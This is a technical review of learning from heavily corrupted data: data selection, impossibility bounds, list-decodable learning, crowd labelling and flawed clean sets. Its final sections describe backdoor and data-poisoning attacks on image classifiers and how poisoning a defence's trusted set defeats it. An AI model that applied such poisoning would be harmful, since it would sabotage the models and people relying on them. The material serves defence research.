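Random selection is a strong baseline because it takes almost no computation and preserves variety. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested LESS, which uses a trusted set, and five methods that don't. It used two large fine-tuning pools, one with over a million examples from 16 sources and the other with more than 440,000 English conversations with ChatGPT. Nearly all the methods failed to beat random selection by a significant margin, even though they had worked on the smaller pools in their original papers.

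Xia, Yu and colleagues found that variety mattered more than the quality of individual examples when the pool came from many sources. Choosing longer examples took little compute and improved results fairly reliably, especially for weaker models such as Llama-3-8B.

These results are weaker evidence against trusted sets than they may seem. Only LESS used one, and LESS is meant to improve a particular skill, whereas this study measured a broad range of abilities. The pools were also reasonably good. A random sample has about the same share of bad data as its pool, so perfect filtering would remove only about 5% of the sample if 5% of the pool is bad, but about 80% if 80% is bad.

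Wan and colleagues cite earlier work in which seemingly effective selection methods were rarely the best choice once the compute budget included selection itself. They propose a bilevel method, CADS, that chooses data for a fixed training budget. In one test, they gave GPT-2 a pool of 1,000 high-quality examples and 9,000 of standard quality. The budget is the number of examples processed, counting repeats, and lower perplexity is better.

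| Perplexity | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality examples only | 8.01 | 8.02 | 8.21 | 8.87 |
| All examples | 8.26 | 8.01 | 7.90 | 7.77 |
| CADS | 8.01 | 7.92 | 7.85 | 7.77 |

Selection helped when the budget was small, but it was no better than using all the data at a budget of 50,000. Training on only the high-quality examples became worse than using all the data, because the model saw each of those examples 50 times. The budget excludes the compute needed to choose the data. Wan and colleagues' formula implies that CADS takes more compute than five full training runs if its selection is used only once.

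None of these language-model experiments had a pool known to be mostly bad. The closest is the GPT-2 test, where 90% of the examples came from the weaker source, but those examples were useful enough that training on all of them matched selection at the largest budget. BLISS discarded 80% of the C4 text it scored because that text ranked lower, not because anyone had found it harmful or wrong. Wan and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 images from five equally large sources with noise rates from 0% to 90%. The average was 45%, just under half. CADS consistently rejected the two noisiest sources, and its accuracy was 0.5 to 2.2 points higher than that from training on the clean source alone.

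A mostly bad pool could also weaken the selection methods. LESS and BLISS both begin by training on random examples from the pool. If most of those examples are harmful or wrong, LESS compares gradients from a model that has learned from them, and BLISS starts its proxy and scoring networks from similar data.

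## How few clean examples can be enough?

The methods covered so far used anywhere from nine trusted examples to 50,000, and the number they needed depended on the pattern of the errors. One branch of theory assumes nothing about that pattern. In this setting, a fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples are independent draws from the distribution of interest with correct labels. An adversary who has seen these examples chooses all the others, including the images. When $\alpha$ is at most one half, no method can guarantee a right answer without trusted examples, but a small number of them can sometimes be enough.

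### Why no method can return one right answer

Suppose five contractors each label 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, and only one is honest. The second shifts every class name by one place, so cats become dogs, dogs become ships and so on around the ten classes. The other three shift the names by two, three and four places. Each contractor's labels are consistent, so each batch looks like the work of an honest contractor.

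Any method that turns these 50,000 labelled images into a single classifier would produce the same classifier whichever of the five contractors gave the correct names, because the dataset would be exactly the same. For any image, the classifier's answer matches at most one contractor's. Its accuracies under the five possibilities therefore add up to at most 100%, so at least one of them is 20% or less, and more data or computing power won't change that.

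The argument works whenever $\alpha$ is at most one half, because two rival groups of size $\alpha$ then fit into the dataset. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives a version for estimating an average, where the fake half of the data is a copy of the real distribution shifted far away. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025) also note in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* that robust estimation is impossible in general if every example has at least a 50% chance of corruption.

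Uniform noise at the same 80% rate does much less harm because its wrong labels are scattered, while each contractor's wrong labels agree with one another. People can also agree on a wrong answer without any adversary. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) cites a survey in which more than 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg).

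### Short lists and verified examples

Charikar and colleagues study two ways around the impossibility. One is list-decodable learning, which Balcan, Blum and Vempala introduced in 2008. The algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be good. A problem is $(m, \epsilon)$ list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can do this with at most $m$ answers, where a good answer is one within error $\epsilon$ of the truth. In the five-contractor example, the list would contain five classifiers, one trained on each batch.

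In semi-verified learning, the algorithm returns a single answer, but it also gets a clean set of $k$ verified examples, which are guaranteed to come from the honest distribution. One picture of a cat with the verified label "cat" would rule out four of the five contractors.

Given $m$ candidates, we can measure each one's error on the verified examples and keep the one with the lowest error. Charikar and colleagues put the number of verified examples needed on the order of $\log m$. The chance that a candidate's measured error is far from its true error shrinks exponentially as examples are added, so doubling the number of candidates requires only a fixed number of extra examples.

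For classifiers, Hoeffding's bound and the union bound give actual numbers. If the best candidate is more accurate than all the others by a gap $g$, it will win as long as every measured error is within $g/2$ of the true one. For 95% confidence, this takes

$$n = \frac{2\ln(40m)}{g^2}$$

clean examples.

| Candidates | 50-point gap | 20-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43 | 265 | 4,239 |
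| 10 | 48 | 300 | 4,794 |
| 1,000 | 85 | 530 | 8,478 |
| 1,000,000 | 141 | 876 | 14,004 |

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and five candidates, 265 clean examples are enough for a 20-point gap, and doubling the number of candidates adds only 35 examples. The gap matters far more than the number of candidates, which may be why 15 clean images were nearly enough in Ren and colleagues' test, where the method only had to identify one suspect class out of ten. If there is no clear gap, 265 examples still guarantee, with the same confidence, a choice at most 20 points worse than the best candidate. These numbers are somewhat pessimistic, since comparing the candidates in pairs on the same images reduces 265 to 220. They also assume that the algorithm made its list of candidates without using the clean examples.

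The reduction also works in the other direction. Suppose a method needs three verified examples, and we have none. With $\alpha = 0.2$, three examples drawn at random from the untrusted data are all honest with probability $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. If we draw 373 such triples and run the method on each as though it were verified, we get a list of 373 answers, and there is a 95% chance that at least one came from an entirely honest triple. For a method that needs $k$ verified examples, the list has on the order of $(1/\alpha)^k$ entries, so this is practical only for very small $k$.

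### Making the list

Producing a short list that contains a good answer is the hard part. The main list-decoding theorem of Charikar and colleagues has three conditions:

- Each data point $i$ has a loss $f_i(w)$ that is strongly convex, which means that it is bowl-shaped and curves upwards at a rate of at least $\kappa$ in every direction.
- A fraction $\alpha$ of the points is honest.
- The gradients of the honest points vary by at most $S$ in any one direction, in the root-mean-square sense. This must hold for every allowed $w$.

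For any $\varepsilon$ up to one half, the algorithm then returns at most $1/((1-\varepsilon)\alpha)$ candidates, one of which satisfies

$$\|\hat w_j - w^*\| \le O\left(\frac{S}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha\,\varepsilon}}\right)$$

where $w^*$ is the best parameter vector for the honest distribution. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is at most five candidates.

The simplest application is estimating the average of points with $d$ coordinates, where the honest points have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in every direction. The theorem requires at least $d/\alpha$ points in total, and one of the $O(1/\alpha)$ candidate averages is within a constant multiple of $\sigma\sqrt{\log(2/\alpha)/\alpha}$ of the true average.

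This error doesn't depend on $d$, whereas the error from averaging $k$ verified points alone is up to about $\sigma\sqrt{d/k}$. Suppose there are 50,000 points with 10,000 coordinates each, and 20% of the points are honest. If we ignore the constant in the bound, the list contains an average within $3.4\sigma$ of the truth. Getting that close with verified points alone would take about 870 of them. The constant could change this comparison a lot, since a related bound in the same paper has a factor of 18.

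The list is short because each plausible candidate needs support from $\alpha n$ points, and few points can support two candidates that are far apart. The supporting groups therefore barely overlap, so only about $1/\alpha$ of them fit into the dataset.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every data point its own copy of the parameters, and fit each copy to its point. Require all the copies to lie inside one ellipse, and penalise the ellipse's size.
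2. If the ellipse is small enough, go to step 5.
3. Otherwise, look for outliers. For each point, find the average of at least $\alpha n/2$ of the copies that fits the point best, and compare its loss with that of the point's own copy.
4. Reduce the weight of the points whose loss rises most, and return to step 1.
5. Group the copies into clusters, repeat the procedure within each cluster, and return one candidate per cluster.

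Separate copies limit the damage because a bad point can affect the honest ones only by stretching the ellipse. To stretch it far, bad points need parameters unlike most others, which makes them detectable in step 3. An honest point has many others like it, so an average of their copies usually fits it well. The proof shows the honest points lose at most half their total weight, however many rounds the algorithm runs.

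Choosing from a list of candidate averages takes very few verified points. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, describe a test that compares two candidates at a time. It projects the verified points onto the line joining the two candidates and picks the candidate closer to the average of the projected points. Because the test uses only one direction, the noise doesn't grow with the number of coordinates. Suppose the clean points are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the best of five candidates is within 1 of the true average. Six verified points are then enough to choose a candidate within 5 of the true average at 95% confidence, whether there are ten coordinates or a million.

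### The price of accuracy

A short list can't be very accurate, because nearby candidates can share supporting points, so a dataset may be compatible with many slightly different answers. Suppose half the data is a standard Gaussian cloud and the honest fraction is $\alpha = 0.2$. The honest data could be a cloud centred half a standard deviation away, since the existing points already supply nearly all of it and adding 0.2% of the dataset in the right place supplies the rest. The remaining half of the data has room for more than 200 such additions, each in a different direction. Any list accurate to within a quarter of a standard deviation would therefore need more than 200 entries.

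Chen, Compton and colleagues prove how long the list has to be for Gaussian data. For error $\epsilon$, the required length is

$$L = \exp\left(\Theta\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\epsilon^2}\right)\right)$$

regardless of the number of coordinates. The number of verified points needed to choose from it is of order $\log L/\epsilon^2$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and all hidden constants set to 1, the list would have about 32,000 entries, and about 41 verified points would be enough.

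The amount of untrusted data required is impractically large, at least of order $d^{\log L} + e^L$, which here is a number with more than 13,000 digits. For fixed $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ the requirement grows only polynomially with $d$, so it counts as efficient in theory. But with 100 coordinates, simply averaging 400 verified points gives the same accuracy, so collecting all that untrusted data would only save checking 359 points.

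In simpler problems, heavily corrupted data adds nothing. Chaudhuri and colleagues let each example have its own known probability of corruption. For data confined to a ball of fixed radius $r$, they show that the best achievable average squared error is, up to a constant factor,

$$r^2 \min_t \left(\frac{1}{N(t)} + t^2\right)$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of examples whose corruption probability is at most $t$. With 1,000 clean examples and 50,000 that are each corrupted with probability 80%, using only the clean ones gives $0.001r^2$, while using everything gives about $0.64r^2$. The best strategy is to discard the noisy data. They prove the same for one-dimensional Gaussians. Untrusted data can help when there are many coordinates, because a few verified points then leave most directions uncertain. How much it can help at best is still an open question.

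These results assume an adversary, so they don't show that noisy labels are useless in practice. Random errors leave much more information in the data than adversarial ones.

### Crowds with a dishonest majority

When several people rate the same items, their agreements and disagreements provide extra evidence. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) consider $n$ workers who rate $n$ items. A fraction $\alpha$ of the workers is reliable, and a manager checks a few items. The goal is to select almost all of the good items, with at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of bad ones in the selection. If a fraction $\beta$ of the items is good, the manager must rate about $1/(\beta\epsilon^2)$ items and each worker about $1/(\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4)$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

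Neither number grows with $n$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the manager would rate about 200 items, which is reasonable, but each worker would have to rate 2.5 million.

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, let each reviewer rate just $r$ randomly chosen items, but assume a huge number of reviewers. Every item has a yes-or-no value, and good reviewers get each item wrong independently with probability $p$. Nearly all the values can then be recovered if

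$$\alpha > \frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}$$

If each reviewer has ten items and good reviewers make no mistakes, it is enough for slightly more than one reviewer in 1,024 to be good. If good reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, the threshold rises to one in 357.

The threshold comes from counting the possible patterns of answers, of which any $r$ items have $2^r$. Good reviewers alone ensure that at least a fraction $\alpha(1-p)^r$ of the reviews of those items match the correct pattern. Above the threshold, this fraction is more than $1/2^r$, so the correct pattern is more common than average. Some other pattern must then be less common than average, and we can rule it out. At the threshold, the bad reviewers can make every pattern equally common, and the dataset then contains no information.

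With $r = 2$, ruling out one pattern for each pair of items is enough to recover nearly everything. If "x is good and y is bad" is impossible, then x being good implies that y is good. Every item has at least one value that would determine the values of at least half of the other items. Meister and Valiant call this the item's optimistic value, and the opposite its pessimistic value. Their algorithm guesses that every item has its pessimistic value and checks a random sample. If every checked item matches the guess, the guess is right for nearly all items. If one doesn't match, that item has its optimistic value, which determines at least half of the others. The algorithm then repeats these steps on the remaining items.

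The number of verified items needed doesn't depend on the total number of items, $n$, but it can still be very large. To allow a fraction $\epsilon$ of errors, it is of order $4^r/\epsilon$, or about 10 million for $r = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. A different argument reduces this to roughly 260, ignoring constants, but the corresponding algorithm takes at least $n^r$ steps. The method also needs about $n^r$ reviewers. For 1,000 items, that is a million reviewers with $r = 2$, a billion with $r = 3$ and $10^{30}$ with $r = 10$. If 20% of reviewers are good, $r$ has to be at least 3.

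The "bad" reviewers may be honest but have different tastes. Meister and Valiant's main example is a shop that wants to know what students like but has only anonymous ratings from all its customers. It could hire a few students to rate some products, then use those ratings to extract students' preferences from the full dataset.

Zeng and Shen study workers who label examples for training a two-class classifier. A fraction $\alpha$ of the workers is reliable, mislabeling any given example with probability at most $\eta$, and the rest may collude. For each example, the algorithm asks a random group of workers. On average, at most a fraction $1-(1-\eta)\alpha$ of the group gives the wrong label, counting both dishonest workers and reliable workers who make mistakes. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.01$, that is 80.2%. The algorithm accepts the majority's label only if at least 95% of the group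 agrees, which leaves room for sampling error.

If agreement is lower, the algorithm asks for a verified label, removes every worker who disagrees with it and starts again. Dishonest workers either give the right answer or risk removal. Each verified label removes at least about 2.5% of the pool at first, and more later. At the rate the proof guarantees, about 40 verified labels are enough to raise the share of reliable workers from 20% to 70%, after which an ordinary majority vote works.

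However, the reliable workers must make very few mistakes. The proof requires $\eta < \alpha/16$, or less than 1.25% when $\alpha = 0.2$, because otherwise their mistakes would get them removed too quickly. The Mechanical Turk workers who relabelled CIFAR-10 were wrong about 18% of the time on average. The algorithm also needs more than 200 workers per example to label 1,000 examples at this value of $\alpha$, and it must be able to ask the remaining workers new questions. It can't clean up an existing dataset that has only one label per image.

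The table compares the requirements, omitting constants and any logarithms that aren't the main term. In the last row, $v$ is the complexity of the set of possible classifiers. For linear classifiers, $v$ is roughly the number of input features.

| Result | Verified examples | Untrusted data | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues, averages | $\log(1/\alpha)$ | $d/\alpha$ points | Polynomial in $n$ and $d$ |
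| Chen, Compton and colleagues | $\log^2(1/\alpha)/\epsilon^4$ | $d^{\log L} + e^L$ points | Polynomial in $d$, at least exponential in $L$ |
| Meister and Valiant | $4^r/\epsilon$ | $n^r$ reviewers | Linear in $n$ for fixed $r$ |
| Zeng and Shen | About $1/\alpha$ if $\eta$ is tiny | $v/(\epsilon\alpha^3)$ crowd labels if $\eta$ is tiny | Polynomial |

### Why the guarantees don't cover deep networks

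A neural network's loss is not convex, so the list-decoding theorem doesn't apply to it. Even for linear classifiers with a convex loss, Charikar and colleagues call their bound "essentially vacuous". The bound limits the excess loss to a multiple of $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, which is at least 1, but a classifier that gives both classes a probability of 50% has a loss of only 0.69. They also prove that one verified example can be enough for some linear models, but with an error bound of the same size.

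The algorithm would also be impractical. For a network with 10 million parameters, 50,000 separate copies would contain 500 billion numbers, and the matrix describing the ellipse would have 100 trillion entries.

Theory for training classifiers on mostly bad data is recent. In *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) describe the two-class case as previously unexplored. Their algorithm returns a single classifier and uses no verified examples. If the whole dataset is $Q$ times as large as its honest part, the classifier's error is at most about $Q$ times the lowest error that any classifier in the chosen family achieves on the whole dataset.

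With $\alpha = 0.2$, $Q$ is 5. If some classifier disagrees with only 2% of all the labels, the error is guaranteed to be at most 10%. But if the bad 80% of the labels consistently follow the opposite rule, the best classifier on the whole dataset disagrees with the honest 20%, and the bound rises to 100%. The result therefore covers bad data that mostly fits the honest rule, which is consistent with the impossibility argument. Klivans and colleagues also prove that no method can improve the bound by more than a factor of two. Their algorithm requires the distribution of the honest inputs, which must be well-behaved, such as a Gaussian, and nobody has such a description for photographs.

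*Personalized Prediction By Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution* (2025) reviews robust list learning, which produces a list of candidate classifiers. The candidates are sparse linear classifiers, which use only a few of their inputs. The definition allows the list to grow polynomially with the number of inputs. If it grew as the cube, 1,000 inputs would give a billion candidates. Choosing among them with a 20-point gap would take only 1,221 clean examples, but it would require evaluating all billion classifiers.

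The selection step carries over to deep networks. Hoeffding's bound applies to any classifier, so if one of five networks is 20 points better than the rest, 265 clean images are enough to identify it, however the networks were trained. But there is no guarantee that any of the networks is good. If each image is marked with the contractor who labelled it, training one network on each contractor's batch gives a list with at least one good network, as long as 10,000 honestly labelled images are enough to train one. If the batches are mixed, practitioners have to produce candidates with the heuristics from earlier sections, and an adversary may have made all of those candidates bad.

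## What if the clean set is flawed?

A few hundred clean images can be enough to pick the best of several networks, but only if certain assumptions about them hold. The methods so far assume that the labels are correct, that the images resemble those the model will see in use, and that they cover every class and subgroup. These methods also assume that the clean set shares no images with the training data and that an attacker can't access it. Some uses of the clean set are harmed by much smaller flaws than others.

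### Wrong labels

Wrong labels spoil the reported error rate first. Suppose a share $r$ of the clean labels is wrong at random. If we ignore the rare matches between wrong predictions and wrong labels, the earlier formula for noisy accuracy gives a model with true error $e$ an expected measured error of

$$e + r - er$$

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten well-known test sets. At that rate, a model with a true error of 5% would have a measured error of 8.1%. Adding more images with equally unreliable labels would narrow the confidence interval around 8.1% without moving the estimate closer to 5%.

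The measured error can also be too low, because a model may have learned the labellers' mistakes. RVL-CDIP is a benchmark for sorting scanned documents into categories. According to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), about 10.5% of the benchmark's labels are wrong, yet models have scored up to 98.8%. A perfect classifier would score about 89.5%, so a model that scores 98.8% must be reproducing most of the wrong labels.

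The 3.3% average covers error rates from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to 10.1% for QuickDraw's sketches. Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag labels that disagreed with a trained model's predictions, then showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The average is a lower bound because the workers never saw errors that the algorithm missed.

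For ImageNet, this procedure gave an error rate of 6%. Experts then reviewed a sample of unflagged images and rejected 16% of the labels, which would put the total near 20%. That figure includes images where two labels apply equally well. Without them, the experts' results imply about 9%.

A newer audit falls in between. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed none of the 1,000 classes. But when Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this careful audit with an earlier one, the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images.

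### When wrong labels change the ranking

As with a noisy validation set, the ranking can change when one model reproduces more of the wrong labels than another. Take 1,000 clean images, 33 of them mislabelled:

| | Right on the other 967 | Matches the wrong label | Gives the correct class instead | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 920 | 23 | 10 | 94.3% | 93.0% |
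| Model B | 910 | 8 | 25 | 91.8% | 93.5% |

Model B is slightly better but scores 2.5 points lower. Label errors can shift the measured gap between two models by up to twice the label error rate, which is 6.6 points here. A larger measured lead can't be due to label errors alone, but it could still be due to sampling error.

Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting ImageNet's labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models. But the ranking changed greatly on the 1,428 images for which workers had agreed on a different label. The large network NASNet came first on these images' original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. To find out how common such errors would have to be to change the overall ranking, the researchers randomly removed correctly labelled images from the test. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when the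 share of mislabelled images rose from 2.9% to 9%.

This probably overstates the advantage of small networks. The alternative labels that the workers confirmed came from a ResNet-50, so networks that make similar predictions have an advantage on the corrected images.

The full relabelling of ImageNet changed some rankings too. On the original labels, the image model DINOv3 scored 0.7 points higher than SigLIP2, which learns from images paired with text. On the new labels, DINOv3 scored 0.7 points lower. GPT-5.4 gained 5.1 points, while EVA-02, the most accurate model in the comparison, gained only 0.05. Part of the change comes from fairer scoring, because Volkov and colleagues count any valid label for an image as correct and leave out images that have none.

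Wrong labels in the clean set harm early stopping least, since even a mostly wrong validation set can often show the right epoch to stop at. Loss correction degrades gradually. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the noise matrix had 30% of cats and 60% of dogs labeled "cat". If 10% of the clean images in each class really belong to the other, the estimates become 33% and 57%. The gap between the rows shrinks from 30 points to 24, and the correction overshoots by a quarter.

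### The wrong images

A clean set can have perfect labels and still misrepresent future use. Suppose a network gets 5% of studio photographs and 25% of phone photographs wrong, and users will submit equal numbers of each. Its true error is 15%. If 900 of the 1,000 clean images are studio photographs, the measured error is 7%, with a standard error of 0.8 points that doesn't include this bias. A practitioner who knows the real proportions can weight the two groups equally. This removes the bias but raises the standard error to 2.2 points, because the 100 phone photographs now get half the weight.

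The error estimate is the first to fail here, but the weighting of training examples may do more damage because it changes the model. One-step reweighting scores each training image by the dot product of its gradient with the average clean gradient. Suppose the clean gradient is (1, 0) for studio photographs and (−0.2, 1) for phone photographs, which makes it (0.4, 0.5) for an equal mix:

| Training image | Gradient | Score with studio images only | Score with an equal mix |
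|---|---|---|---|
| Studio, correct label | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Phone, correct label | (−0.2, 0.9) | −0.20 | 0.37 |
| Phone, wrong label | (0.1, −0.9) | 0.10 | −0.41 |

If the clean set contains only studio images, the correctly labelled phone photograph gets no weight and the mislabelled one gets some. The loss on the clean set would still fall, so nothing would look wrong.

Loss correction is less sensitive to the mix of classes in the clean set, because it estimates each row of the noise matrix separately. Too many cats won't bias the cat row. But if annotators mislabel phone photographs more often than studio photographs, a clean set of studio photographs will make the training labels look more reliable than they are.

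Missing subgroups cause the same trouble on a smaller scale, and they hurt weighting and selection before they noticeably affect the average error. In a retinal scan example from *Interactive Reweighting for Mitigating Label Quality Issues* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a reweighting method had given negative weights to four correctly labelled scans of one disease. These scans showed a typical symptom that none of the validation scans of that disease had. An expert added two of the four to the validation set, and the other two then received positive weights. Test accuracy rose from 66.1% to 68.1%.

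### Choosing which examples to label

A random clean set represents the training images on average, but a very small one leaves gaps. Wu, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Select Pivotal Samples for Meta Re-weighting*, choose the images to check so that they give a clear signal about as many training images as possible. If $g_j$ is the gradient of training image $j$, they look for a set $S$ that maximises

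$$\sum_{j} \Big|\sum_{i \in S} g_j \cdot g_i\Big|$$

A large value means the weights will move decisively towards 0 or 1. Trying every set would take far too long, so Wu and colleagues group the training images by gradient, using a version of k-means, and pick the image nearest the centre of each group. The gradient depends partly on the correct label, which nobody knows yet, so they use only the part that doesn't depend on it.

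They tested this with 60% of the training labels wrong. Under flip noise, the most common label for every class was therefore wrong.

| Dataset and noise | Images checked | Random choice | Best of four other selection methods | Gradient clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, flip | 20 | 85.7% | 92.8% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 50 | 73.6% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10, flip | 50 | 76.0% | 78.6% | 80.9% |
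| CIFAR-100, uniform | 200 | 42.3% | 46.0% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-100, flip | 200 | 45.3% | 47.1% | 53.1% |

With flip noise, the base model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 40.2%, about the share of training labels that were correct. Fifty images with checked labels raised it to 76% even when they were chosen at random, and choosing them carefully added another 5 percentage points.

Clustering helped most with difficult images. Wu and colleagues used MNIST with 80% noise to measure how often a correctly labelled image got a higher weight than a mislabelled one. Over the whole training set, this happened 92% of the time even with random choice. Among the 1,000 images closest to the boundary between classes, it happened only 59% of the time, and gradient clustering raised that to 85%. Computing the gradients took 2.5 hours. A simpler version that uses only the network's last layer took three minutes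 but was usually slightly less accurate.

A clean set chosen this way is no longer a random sample, so its error rate doesn't estimate the error on new images. Estimating that error still requires a separate random sample.

### Repairing a clean set

Reweighting can help find wrong labels in the clean set. Because the clean gradient is an average, the score of a training image is a sum of contributions from individual clean images. Yang and colleagues built Reweighter, a tool that displays these contributions. If a clean image gives high scores to training images that look mislabelled and low scores to ones that look correct, its own label is worth checking. The tool also automatically reduces the influence of such clean images.

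They tried it on 36,000 clothing photographs, about 38% of them mislabeled. A program had picked 140 of these photographs as the validation set, so some validation labels were wrong too. Test accuracy was 57.8% without reweighting, 70.5% with an existing reweighting method and 71.9% after the automatic adjustment. An expert then corrected 22 validation labels, many of them confusions between sweaters and other knitwear, and judged whether 132 training examples were good or bad. Accuracy rose to 75.4%.

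The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the corrected validation labels from the effect of the training checks. Four experts also used an earlier tool that corrects training labels directly. They needed an average of 297 exact labels and an hour and a half to reach about the same accuracy, compared with 23 exact labels, 156 simpler judgements and just over half an hour with Reweighter.

### Overlap with the training data

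If clean images also appear in the training data, the error estimate is again the first thing affected. The RVL-CDIP audit found that about 35% of test pages had a near-duplicate in the training set. If a network had a 20% error on new pages but recalled every duplicate correctly, its measured error would be 13%.

When most training labels are wrong, overlap between the clean set and the training set can make validation accuracy too low. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 clean images are also in the training set, 80 of them with wrong labels. A network that has memorised its training labels will get those 80 wrong, however well it does on new images. This overlap does little harm to reweighting and may even help it, because a copy of a mislabelled training image with a checked label helps expose the error.

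Removing duplicates doesn't remove clues that both sets share. In RVL-CDIP, 92% of the documents carry an identification code added during litigation, and a classifier that sees only these codes is 69% accurate. A clean set from the same archive would reward a model for reading them. (Overusing the clean set also destroys its independence, as an earlier section explained.)

### When an attacker can reach the clean set

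Many defences against data poisoning start from a small set of examples presumed to be clean. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) put bad examples into that set for five such defences. Several of the tests involved a backdoor, which makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern.

| Defence and measure | Pure clean set | Bad examples added | Result |
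|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: share of poisons found | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.1% |
| MNTD: score for detecting backdoored networks (50% is chance) | 99.9% | 10 in 1,000 | 62.8% |
| Neural Cleanse: attack success after backdoor removal | 18.8% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.7% |
| I-BAU: attack success after backdoor removal | 12.6% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.8% |
| Meta-Weight-Net: accuracy with 20% random label noise | 91.2% | 20 in 100 | 81.8% |

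According to the paper's abstract, performance collapses with less than 1% of bad examples, but only the I-BAU test used so few. Meta-Weight-Net was much more robust. With a fifth of the labels in its clean set wrong, it kept more than half of its gain over the 70.0% accuracy measured without any defence. Random errors partly cancel out when gradients are averaged, whereas a single well-made poisoned example can defeat a detector that relies on every example being clean.

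Human inspection doesn't reliably produce a clean set either. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and gave each 1,000 images, 10% of which were poisoned. The inspectors caught about 92% of the images poisoned only by changing the label, but missed over 86% of those poisoned by altering the image slightly and keeping its label. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images. At these rates, inspection would reduce the share of poisoned images from 10% to about 1% for changed labels, but only to about 9.5% for altered images.

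### Sifting out a clean subset

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, extracts a clean subset from the poisoned data without any trusted examples. A model trained only on clean data should have a high loss on poisoned data, because an attack changes the images, the labels or both. Meta-Sift therefore looks for the split of the dataset where training on one part gives the highest loss on the other:

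$$\max_q \sum_i (1-q_i)\,\ell_i\big(w^*(q)\big), \qquad w^*(q) = \arg\min_w \sum_i q_i\,\ell_i(w)$$

The weight $q_i$ is near 1 for examples in the training part and near 0 for the rest. As in Meta-Weight-Net, a small network computes the weights from the losses. The procedure is:

1. Train a classifier on all the data for one epoch.
2. In a second pass, alternately update the classifier and the weighting network.
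3. Repeat with different random seeds to get several such pairs.
4. Apply random crops, rotations and blurring to the images, and average the weights that the pairs assign.
5. Keep the examples with the highest average weight in each class.

On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images in under ten minutes, and none was poisoned under any of the twelve attacks tested. It also selected clean subsets in the reported tests on groups of ten ImageNet classes. With traffic-sign images selected by Meta-Sift, I-BAU reduced one attack's success rate to 10.7%, compared with 12.6% for a genuinely clean set and 96.6% for a random sample of the poisoned data.

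Meta-Sift assumes that poisons are a minority in every class. The attacks tested poisoned at most a third of the targeted class, or 20% of the whole dataset. If a consistent set of wrong labels made up the majority, the method could just as well return those, as the impossibility argument in the previous section implies. It is also reliable only for subsets of up to about 5% of the data. Zeng and colleagues suspect that it favours unusually consistent examples, which would make a sifted set too easy for measuring error.

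### Using verified poisons

An inspection thorough enough to certify clean examples may also uncover some poisons. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses both clean examples and poisons. Its standard verified set for CIFAR-10 has just two clean images from each of the ten classes plus two poisons, 22 in total.

Training a classifier on 22 images would overfit, so SAGE compares images instead. A network first learns from a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to give images of the same class similar features. SAGE then freezes this network and estimates the probability that a training image $x$ is poisoned:

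$$\hat p(x) = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s(x,j)}\, y_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s(x,j)}}$$

Here $s(x,j)$ is the cosine similarity between the features of $x$ and those of verified image $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. The scale $\tau$ determines how much more the closest matches count. SAGE removes $x$ if the result is at least 0.5. If the verified set has 20 clean images and two poisons, $x$ is removed only if it resembles the poisons enough to outweigh ten times as many clean images.

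Han and colleagues tested three attacks at three strengths, each time poisoning 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The attacks changed images but not labels, and each was designed to make the network misclassify one chosen image. In every setting, SAGE found at least 480 of the poisoned images on average while removing 1.5–2.0% of the training data. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean. The attacks' success rates fell from 15–100% to at most 5%.

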